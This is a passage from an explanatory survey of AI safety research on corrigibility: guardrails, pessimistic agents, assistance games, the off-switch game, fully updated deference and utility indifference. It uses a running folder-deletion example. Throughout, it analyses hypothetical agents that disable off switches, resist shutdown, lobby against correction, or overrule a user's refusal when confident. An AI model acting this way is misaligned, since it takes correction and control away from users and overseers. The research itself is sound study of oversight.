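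α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

Suppose the agent assigns a 90 percent probability to the theory that the user wants the folder deleted and 10 percent to the theory that the user needs it. The guardrail keeps the second theory if α is 0.1 or less. If the true theory had a prior probability of 50 percent and the designers wanted 95 percent confidence, α would have to be below 0.025, so the guardrail would keep the second theory and block the deletion.

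The proof assumes that the true theory has nonzero prior probability and that the agent can calculate the posterior exactly. A simpler bound uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and estimated harm. This bound requires independent data from an unchanging source, which an agent rarely has because its own actions affect what it sees. It also holds only after the agent has enough data, and the theorem does not specify how much.

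Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated agent that chose among 10 options on each of up to 25 turns. The agent sought high rewards, but any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. When α was low, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged the theories' estimates of harm, and sometimes did worse on both explosions and reward.

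Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10 percent per turn. An agent that takes a 10 percent risk 25 times has a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion. An agent that cleaned up a disk folder by folder would have the same problem.

Some uncertainty will not go away with more data. For example, as long as records of harm are accurate, the theory that harm has occurred and the theory that someone has recorded harm predict the same observations. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories and treating interference with the records as harmful, so that the agent avoids interfering in the first place. They list excessive caution as an open problem, because a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful.

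### Avoiding what has never happened

A guardrail of this kind needs someone to specify harm, at least in words. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent designed to avoid disasters that nobody had thought to describe. The agent receives rewards and is uncertain how its actions will affect the world, including those rewards. It ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps just enough of the most probable ones for their combined probability to reach a set level, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

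Such an agent would be reluctant to try anything new, so it has a mentor, a person or a trusted program, that can choose an action for it. It calls on the mentor if its own worst-case value is zero, or if the mentor could earn considerably more under a randomly drawn model.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of calling on the mentor falls towards zero. They also proved that, for any event in a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it.

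The safety proof gives the true world model a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the event has not happened, the data cannot favour one over the other. If the agent considers enough of its posterior to include the twin, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. It will therefore do something else or let the mentor decide. The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

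1 − (1 − s) / (c × w)

Here, s is the share of the posterior that the agent considers, w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the twin's prior probability divided by the true model's. If w is 1 percent and c is 0.001, the agent has to consider 99.99999 percent of its posterior for the guarantee to reach 99 percent.

The theorem applies only if the agent's models include the true world and the mentor doesn't cause the disaster either. The calculation is intractable except with very simple models. Cohen and Hutter also cite earlier experiments in which an agent that always planned for the worst case did more harm than good.

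This kind of caution is better suited to preventing new kinds of disaster than ordinary misunderstandings. If the mentor has already deleted many old folders, deleting one more is not unprecedented. The agent would need something in its records to distinguish this folder from the others, and those records might not show the user's unspoken wish to keep it.

### Handing over when the expected value falls

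In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) produced similar caution in an agent that simply maximises expected value. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue in familiar situations. In a new situation, even a small chance of −L sharply lowers the expected value. If it falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

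Suppose there is a probability p that the agent will receive −L from now on. Its expected value is then at most

1 − (L + 1) × p

If L is 999, a p of 0.2 percent is enough to make the mentor take over. The averaging result still applies to this agent. It is cautious because its designers told it to consider a very large loss possible, and they settle the scale problem by deliberately choosing that large number.

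Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from safe exploration. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually matches or outperforms its best mentor almost all the time. In the first T steps, the expected number on which it falls noticeably short grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3). The expected number of safety handovers is also limited:

safety handovers ≤ L / (1 − γ) × ln(1 / w)

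As before, w is the prior probability of the true world model, and γ discounts later rewards.

The safety theorem covers any event that a computer program can recognise from the agent's history. If the shortest such program is K bits long, the agent's own policy will never cause the event before a mentor does, as long as

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where C is a constant. Every extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required L. Protecting against events that take 10 more bits to describe therefore raises the limit on safety handovers about a thousandfold.

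The design is simpler than Cohen and Hutter's, and its safety bound does not depend on how complex the environment is. But nobody can compute the design exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen have yet to test an approximation. The agent cannot distinguish good new events from bad ones, so it may be unable to achieve anything its mentors could not. It might also build a successor that lacks its restrictions and that its mentors may be unable to stop.

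## Why an uncertain agent may defer: assistance games and the off switch

The agent that found the old project folder could not ask its user, so it had to choose between deleting the folder and leaving it alone. If the user is available, the agent can also wait for the user to decide. Assistance games give a way to calculate the value of waiting.

### One reward for two players

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that watches people in the morning and infers that they want coffee doesn't need to want coffee for itself. Second, IRL assumes that people act as if the robot weren't there, but someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches it poorly. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where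 the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the steam button does or try making a cup.

In an assistance game, θ (theta) stands for what the person wants. Only the person observes θ, but both players know the prior probability of each possible θ. On each turn, they see the situation s, choose their actions a_H and a_R, and see what the other has chosen. A single reward then counts for both of them:

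R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The person teaches and the robot learns because doing so increases their shared reward, although the definition requires neither. Fern and colleagues had proposed a similar model, but they treated the person as part of the environment, which gave the person no reason to teach.

In the paper's main example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

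Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expected this would conclude only that θ was below 0.5, take the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. But if the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

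People therefore have good reason to violate IRL's assumption, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect experienced users to do so. They also simulated a person steering a robot around a map to show it which places were valuable. An efficient demonstration went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstration chosen to teach visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots did better after teaching demonstrations than after efficient ones.

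Planning for two players with private information is usually extremely hard. It is easier here because the best policies depend only on the current situation and the robot's posterior over θ. The problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of planning when part of the situation is hidden. But this assumes that the person and the robot can agree on their policies in advance, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality".

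### The value of waiting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait.

| The robot's choice | Value if the person would allow the action | Value if the person would stop it |
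|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | U | 0 |

Acting at once has an expected value of E[U], and switching off is worth 0. Without the person, the robot can therefore expect at most max(E[U], 0). If it waits, a rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is worth max(U, 0), so waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)].

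Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as E[U] and at least as large as 0:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is a case of a theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

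For the folder, U is 10 with a probability of 90 percent and −60 with a probability of 10 percent. Deleting it at once is worth 3. Waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

or 8 if asking the user costs 1. The gain of 6 before that cost is the 10 percent chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss of 60 that the user would prevent. The agent should therefore ask as long as the question costs less than 6.

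An agent whose fixed reward function gave 3 points for deletion would not ask, because the user's answer could not increase its reward and could take away the 3 points. It made the same choice as the uncertain agent in the earlier case only because nobody was available to answer.

The user's decision has this value only because it depends on what the user wants. If a power cut had a 50 percent chance of stopping the deletion, waiting would be worth 1.5, and the agent would do better to prevent the power cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Soares and colleagues, who tried to modify a given utility function so that an agent would accept being switched off. At best, that approach made the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

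The incentive to wait grows with the agent's uncertainty, but making the agent as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. Suppose the evidence justifies 99.9 percent confidence that the user wants a certain folder deleted. Asking would lower utility by 1 and prevent an expected loss of only 0.06. An agent programmed to stay at 90 percent confidence would ask anyway, for an expected net loss of 0.94 each time. In simulations of the off-switch game, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

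The proof also requires the person to choose well and have the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that if the AI and the person observe different things, the AI may have reason to disable its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational.

### Learning first or learning while acting

An older plan was to learn the reward function first and optimise it afterwards. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive version that people once discussed as a way to align AI. Developers would run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function for human values, then train an AI to maximise it.

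In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues compared this kind of reward learning with assistance. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues credit them with showing that an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning can. Shah and colleagues also showed that once the designers have fixed a model of how the person behaves, finding the best assistant is a single-agent POMDP. The agent in a POMDP values a question by how much the answer will improve its later actions, so it can directly compare asking the question with doing something useful.

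Suppose a user needs 20 gigabytes of disk space and has 40 old folders. An agent that had to learn the reward first would need to find out which of the 40 the user wants to keep before it started, or act on its average guess about some of them. An assistant that can act while it is still learning could empty the trash without asking, find that it was still 5 gigabytes short, and ask about one folder. While it waited for the answer, it could delete temporary files that nobody would want.

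Reward learning is easier to compute, because the agent plans for only one reward function. People can also inspect that function before the agent acts on it. An assistant's model of the person has to predict how they will respond to the assistant as well as what they would do alone. If the model wrongly predicts that the user will object in time, the assistant may delete something the user needs.

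### Asking with the help of a predictor

An agent built on Scientist AI would finish training before it started work, as in reward learning. But it could still learn about its user's goal during the task, as an assistant does, by adding new evidence to the context of its queries.

The predictor would not seek out that evidence. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, Scientist AI averages over them and has no drive to find out which is right. It could keep assigning a 90 percent probability to the user wanting the folder deleted, however harmful a mistaken deletion would be. The scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor, would have to ask the user, add the reply to the context and query the predictor again.

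To decide whether to ask, the scaffold could first query the predictor about each possible reply, including how likely it is and what the user would probably want if they gave it. It could then calculate

value of asking = Σ P(reply) × value of the best action after that reply − value of the best action now − cost of asking

If the user always answers truthfully, this comes to 9 − 3 − 1 = 5 for the folder. The predictor would treat a real reply as a record of what the user said, so "keep it" would be strong but not conclusive evidence about what the user wants.

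Whether such an agent defers therefore depends on its scaffold as well as its probabilities. If programmers didn't include asking the user among its possible actions, even an agent with a perfect predictor would delete the folder. Another difficulty is that the robot in the off-switch game gets evidence only from the user's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself. For example, an agent that could search the user's old emails and query the predictor again might have less reason to wait for an answer.

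Researchers have begun to build language-model agents that weigh whether a question is worth asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weigh the expected benefit of a question against the mental effort of answering it. This takes the stakes into account, which a rule of asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold would not. At 90 percent confidence, it makes sense to ask before deleting a folder but probably not before choosing a desktop background.

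*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a whole conversation as an assistance game and represents the user's possible intentions in ordinary language. In its tests, the assistant's model of the user differs from the simulated user it talks to. This makes the tests more realistic, because an exact model would give the assistant an unfair advantage.

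An agent may also be able to look for the missing information itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies an agent that can either search or ask a person whose attention is limited. The best policy sets two limits on the number of failed searches, one for when to ask and another for when to stop searching after asking. If asking places little burden on the person, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits.

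### Building houses with a hidden plan

Most early assistance games were tiny, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues created one in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in an 11×10×10-block space, and only the person can see the plan. Correctly placing or removing a block earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

The researchers first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant easily learned to build houses when it had the plan, but without it learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early attempts were wrong and lost it points. It built 7 percent of the house when the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks and added a training signal for correct placements. But they warn that such a reward could be dangerous, since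 an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates inferring the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant then uses these predictions to simulate possible moves, with a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level. The assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the number of blocks a simulated person had to place or break from 200 to 158.

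The assistant also needed a realistic human model to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. A simulated person based on the noisy-choice model predicted these people's actions badly and built far too fast, finishing 99 percent of a house in 10 minutes, while real people finished 80 percent. A model that imitated the recorded actions predicted them much better but finished only 41 percent. Combining imitation with planning raised this to 75 percent, and assistants trained with such combined models were the most helpful overall.

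The researchers used this combined model as the simulated person and compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained much as language models are. One predicted the person's next actions and carried them out when it was confident, much like code-completion software. The other was further trained to imitate a skilled human helper.

| Assistant | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
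|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a human helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant that imitated a human helper, and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On average, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

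This is good evidence that an agent can act usefully while uncertain which of an enormous number of possible goals is the right one. But the task was easier than most real requests because the house plans showed participants exactly what they were supposed to want. The experiment also did not test whether the assistant would let someone switch it off.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to this simulated user, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would score it on the task and not on the user's impression.

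### Treating an action as a signal

A robot that ignores the possibility of teaching can become impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) demonstrates this with a small building task. A person and a robot have stacked one block on another. Each has one more block to place, and the person goes first. The person wants either shape A, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top.

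Ordinary IRL assumes that the person ignores the robot. Someone who wanted A would then always place their block at the side, while someone who wanted B would do so half the time. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, seeing a block at the side raises it to

2b / (1 + b)

If b is 20 percent, the new probability of A is 33 percent. The robot still assigns B a higher probability, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape for someone who wants A. If the person starts on top instead, that rules out A. A person who wants A therefore cannot get it whenever b is below one third.

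Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot consider how the person would expect it to react. Someone who wants B and is thinking about the robot will put their block on top, because a block at the side might make the robot think they want A. If the robot assumes that the person reasons this way and chooses almost perfectly, seeing a block at the side makes it nearly certain that they want A, however unlikely A seemed before.

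They prove that this single round of reasoning produces the best possible pair of strategies if every goal has its own signal and signalling requires no extra effort from the person. It requires none here because the two blocks in B can go down in either order. The calculation is fast enough to do during a task, but it does not cover cases where one action is the best signal for several goals. They tested it only on this two-shape example, without human participants.

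The method can backfire if people aren't thinking about the robot. Suppose people want A 20 percent of the time and the robot knows this. If both players otherwise choose perfectly, they complete the right shape this often:

| What the robot assumes | The person ignores the robot | The person considers the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The person ignores it | 80% | 80% |
| The person considers it | 60% | 100% |

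*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves more generally that a robot does better when it overlooks someone's teaching than when it sees teaching where there is none. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that treating actions as signals gives people more control even when the robot's model of them is wrong. In the block example, treating actions as signals does let everyone who wants A get it, but people who want B and ignore the robot now get the wrong shape half the time.

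### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

A person and an assistant might also develop their signals through practice. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game with many rounds, in which the person's preference can change between rounds. The person sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only that action. Both then learn what reward they received.

The researchers provide efficient learning algorithms for both players. As the number of rounds grows, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP equals NP, which would mean randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

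Progress towards the 63 percent can be slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, cutting the remaining shortfall per round to a tenth of its size takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. It takes about 100 times as many if the players start with a shared code that links sequences of the person's actions to strategies for the assistant.

The guarantee requires the person to follow the algorithm too. It also assumes that the assistant's actions do not affect the sequence of preferences, so it does not cover an assistant that changes what people want. And the assistant learns from the true reward after every round, but that reward is often available only after the damage is done. In the project folder example, the agent would receive the reward of −60 after deleting the folder.

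## When deference fails

In the folder example, asking the user was worth 8 and deleting the folder immediately was worth 3. The advantage of asking shrinks if the user makes mistakes or if the agent is already very confident. It can disappear if the agent has the wrong model of what the user wants.

### Users who make mistakes

The figure of 8 assumes that the user always answers correctly. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

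0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−60) − 1 = 8 − 15e

This falls below 3 when the user is wrong more than a third of the time, so the agent would then do better to delete the folder without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and a toddler could not recognise a fault or respond to it sensibly, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about the value of an action form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they calculate the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative as

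σ² × S − |μ| × P(correction)

A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. S measures how sharply the person becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises. Greater uncertainty therefore gives the robot a reason to wait only if the person tends to allow good actions and stop bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

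Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue that some disobedience is desirable. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. They prove that a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, provided its model is correct. The best robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational.

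The error rate that rules out deference can be much lower than a third. In an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. It assigns equal probability to every value from −10 to 90 that the booking could have for the user. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a user who is never wrong is worth 40.5. If the user's answer has more than about a 1.2 percent chance of being misleading, the assistant should book without asking. People mishear questions, lie about what they want and deceive themselves, so a higher rate is easy to imagine.

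The assistant could also listen to the user and then decide for itself. But if 2 percent of answers were misleading, it would book the hotel even after a "no". The refusal would lower its probability that the user wants the hotel from 90 to about 16 percent, but booking would still be worthwhile on average because the user would gain 45 on average if they wanted the hotel and lose only 5 on average if they didn't. Neth uses this case to distinguish learning from deference, since an agent can value information about what people want and still overrule them.

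Overruling the user is reasonable if the assistant's prior is reasonable. But Neth points out that a good prior over people's preferences is presumably as hard to write as a good reward function, and the off-switch game was supposed to make an agent safe without either.

### Fully updated deference

An agent can also stop deferring because it is too confident. If the user always answers correctly and p is the probability that they want the folder deleted, deleting it at once is worth 70p − 60 and asking is worth 10p − 1. Asking is better only if p is below 59/60, or about 98.3 percent. At 98 percent confidence, just below that limit, the agent should stop asking if the user is wrong more than 1.8 percent of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that deferring is never the best choice if the agent has no uncertainty and the person is fallible.

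In Yudkowsky's "problem of fully updated deference", an agent that is unsure of its goal might learn what people know about that goal by watching and questioning them, and then act without them. If the agent can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off, because once off it could not act on what it would have learned.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an agent that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, and the agent learns that blue paperclips were wrong. Letting the programmer switch it off would leave people to pursue whatever they really want, but the agent expects to do better by staying on, finding out which of the other two goals is right and pursuing it. If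 people want none of the three, the agent will never discover its mistake.

Russell replied to Astral Codex Ten that an agent could become certain of such a bad goal only if its prior gave every better goal a probability of zero. If the prior left out the exact goal but included one that would deliver 99.9 percent of the value, he argued, people would probably still be better off than through their own efforts. He also argued from the off-switch result that an agent planning to stay on and observe should tell people its plan and let them decide, unless it is certain they would allow it. He sees no problem with continued observation if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

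Yudkowsky answered that the agent can stop investigating while still uncertain, once it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering. It then maximises the average of the goals it hasn't ruled out. He expects this average to be far from human values under any learning rule people currently know how to write. A perfect rule would produce an agent that people could safely leave running, but they still could not correct it, so any mistake in the rule would be permanent.

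Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an agent's model of what people want can be wrong in a way people cannot correct. The limits on inferring goals from behaviour suggest it can. Some wrong goals predict exactly the same behaviour as the right one, so an agent whose prior strongly favoured one of them would stay confidently wrong.

The problem matters most for an agent built on a predictor like Scientist AI, which would have learned from an enormous record of human behaviour before the agent's first task. A robot in an assistance game usually starts out with little information about the person's goal, so it has a lot to gain from asking. The predictor might assign 99 percent probability to the user wanting the folder deleted, in which case deletion is worth 9.3 and asking is worth 8.9. The user might still know something that no record contains, such as what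 a client said on the phone that morning, but the agent will ask only if it assigns such a surprise a high enough probability.

Developers could check the agent's confidence by making it ask about a random sample of folders, even when it calculates that it should act. Suppose it asks reliable users about 100 folders that it is 99 percent confident they want deleted. If the figure is right, about one user will refuse, and the unnecessary questions will have caused a total loss of 40, less than the loss from one wrongly deleted folder. If only 90 percent of the users want deletion, about ten will refuse, and the developers will know that the agent is overconfident.

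Such a check needs many similar decisions and users who give reliable answers. It would not help with Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, because there would be no earlier cases to compare the plan with.

### Mistakes in the agent's model

An agent may also misunderstand what a refusal means. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. The AI is uncertain what that is and learns from the person's instructions. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer has put the wrong sign in the AI's reward function, so it counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

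The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. This causes the loss of 50 in 5 percent of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2 in any game, the person expects to lose overall. Giving the person a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty AI expects to gain more by continuing. If the folder agent had the same fault and counted the loss of 60 as a gain, a user's "no" would make it more confident that deletion was worth 60.

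The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the robot's posterior is correct. Carey notes that a faulty prior could cause the same problem as a faulty reward function.

A model can also leave out something people care about. For example, an agent that considered only the size and age of folders would treat an order to keep a large, old one as a mistake. Milli and colleagues simulated a person giving orders to a robot with ten possible actions, which the person judged by ten features. When the robot's model lacked some of these features, it obeyed less often than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often and still did better than one that always obeyed.

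A simulated robot lost little by considering features that turned out not to matter, which supports Russell's preference for broad priors. Carey doubts that developers could make a prior broad enough. The agent would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter. Exact reasoning about every possible world and goal is intractable, so developers would have to use approximations, and a bug in one could remove the uncertainty that was supposed to make the agent defer.

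Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. Their robot acts on whichever goal makes the person's orders most probable. If its model is adequate, the robot should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, because it has no earlier orders to weigh against that one. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders while checking whether it would have followed each one had that order come first. If it would often have disobeyed, it obeys all later orders. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

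Carey objects that a faulty model can pass this test. Suppose the agent's model does not distinguish moving a folder to the recycle bin from erasing it permanently. The user always chooses the recycle bin, and the agent correctly predicts "delete" every time. Once it starts acting for itself, it erases every folder.

### When the agent knows something the user does not

An agent with the right goal and a perfectly rational user may still have reason to act without permission. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber and colleagues give the example of an assistant with a piece of code for deleting files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The code is either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it has. All four combinations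 are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, its request gives the user no information about the code. A user with version 1.0 will refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 will agree, because it is worth 2. The average result is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, which at worst causes a small loss. The user can still stop modern code from crashing version 1.0.

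Garber and colleagues prove that an AI loses nothing by always deferring to a person who knows everything relevant that it knows. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask before running code. If the user knows the full number, the assistant should run one of the two kinds of code without asking.

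The assistant could remedy this by telling the user which kind of code it had. The user could then make the right choice in all four cases, and the average result would be 2. Garber and colleagues show that an assistant that can report everything it has observed can always defer. But if it can report only part of what it has observed, allowing it one more possible message can, in some games, change its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. This is a serious limitation for an agent whose predictor was trained on far more than the agent could explain to a user.

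In these games, acting without permission gives the best results by definition, but it may still do harm because, as Garber and colleagues note, the shared payoff may not capture everything the person cares about. They leave open how often situations like their examples occur in practice.

### Agents that avoid information

Deference also depends on how an agent makes decisions. The theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision applies to agents that maximise expected value and are certain to update their beliefs correctly. Neth argues that real AI agents may meet neither condition.

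Agents whose decision rules give extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid information because it could be misleading. For example, a worst-case agent would not ask about the folder if the user might be wrong, because a mistaken "yes" would lead to a loss of 61 and leaving the folder alone would lose nothing. Here the agent's caution protects the folder, but with a different zero point it would delete the folder without asking. Neth considers the reply that people should not build such agents, but points out that many people dislike risk and might want agents that share this attitude.

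Maximising expected value does not remove the difficulty. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so an agent has reason to doubt that it will always update correctly. If it has any such doubt, there is some situation in which refusing free information has the highest expected value.

These results rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show how often an agent would refuse to defer. Neth replies that a single refusal could be catastrophic if it caused an irreversible change, and that advocates of assistance games have given no reason to expect refusals to be extremely rare. He also argues that interesting guarantees of deference rest on strong assumptions that may not hold for real agents, while weaker assumptions apply more widely but prove little.

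### Accepting correction without uncertainty

Designers could instead build the agent to accept correction regardless of its posterior. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two ways to do this. Designers can make an agent indifferent to shutdown by adjusting its reward, or make it plan as if shutdown will never happen.

An addition of this kind seems necessary if an agent only maximises expected reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a no-go result for such agents in a setting where shutdown is worth 0 but the agent still earns a positive reward in states people consider catastrophic. An agent that knew it was in one of those states would expect to earn more by continuing to operate than by shutting down.

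In Carey's game, forcing the AI to obey shutdown commands makes the result positive again. The person tells the AI to take the safe action and, if it disobeys, tells it to shut down. This earns 1 in the 90 percent of cases without the fault and 0 in the rest. But if the faulty AI can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can give the shutdown command, it will take that route. A large reward for shutting down would make AIs without the fault shut down too. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove or avoid.

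Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, develops the idea of indifference. His agent has a permanent "container" reward function, which refers to a "payload" reward function that authorised people can replace through a terminal. Without further changes, the agent would have a reason to influence them, because some payloads are easier to satisfy than others. Holtman therefore compensates it for every replacement:

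reward = new payload's reward + V(old payload) − V(new payload)

V is the total reward the agent would expect if it kept that payload. Suppose the folder agent expects 3 under its current payload, and the user replaces that payload with one under which the agent expects 0. The agent receives 3 in compensation, so it gains nothing by preventing the replacement. If the agent expected 10 under the new payload, its compensation would be −7, so it would also gain nothing by encouraging the replacement.

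Holtman tested this in a simulated car factory. The agent earned 2 points for every petrol car and 1 for every electric car, and in each round it could build 10 cars of either kind. After six rounds, the people in the simulation decided they no longer wanted petrol cars and replaced the payload. The agent could delay this by building only 9 petrol cars in a round and using the remaining resources to lobby. Each round of lobbying lowered its score by 2 points, while each round of delay raised it by 10. Without compensation, the agent lobbied whenever lobbying was effective enough, and a sufficiently persuasive agent prevented the replacement entirely. With compensation, it never lobbied, however persuasive it was.

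Holtman proves that the agent always acts as if its current payload will never change. If an isolation condition on the terminal holds, the agent is also indifferent to who or what controls future changes. It therefore accepts corrections even when it is certain of its goal, so fully updated deference is no longer a problem. The payload could even be a posterior over goals. Holtman suggests that designers could add his method to a learning agent as an independent emergency switch.

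Indifference also has drawbacks. The agent may have no reason to protect the terminal from an intruder, and it will accept a harmful payload as readily as a better one. It might take the terminal apart for useful components or build another agent that has no terminal. Carey found a similar weakness in a simpler form of indifference, under which the AI would avoid the shutdown command for even a tiny benefit. Holtman says that additional safety measures can reduce some of these risks but that others are much harder to address.

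### When right and wrong confidence look the same

The case for requiring an agent to obey corrections is strongest when people cannot tell whether its confidence is justified. Suppose an agent is 99 percent sure that the user wants a folder deleted, and knows that users give the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. If the user sees what it is about to do and says no, its confidence falls to about 92 percent. Deletion still has a positive expected value, so without a binding rule the agent would delete the folder anyway.

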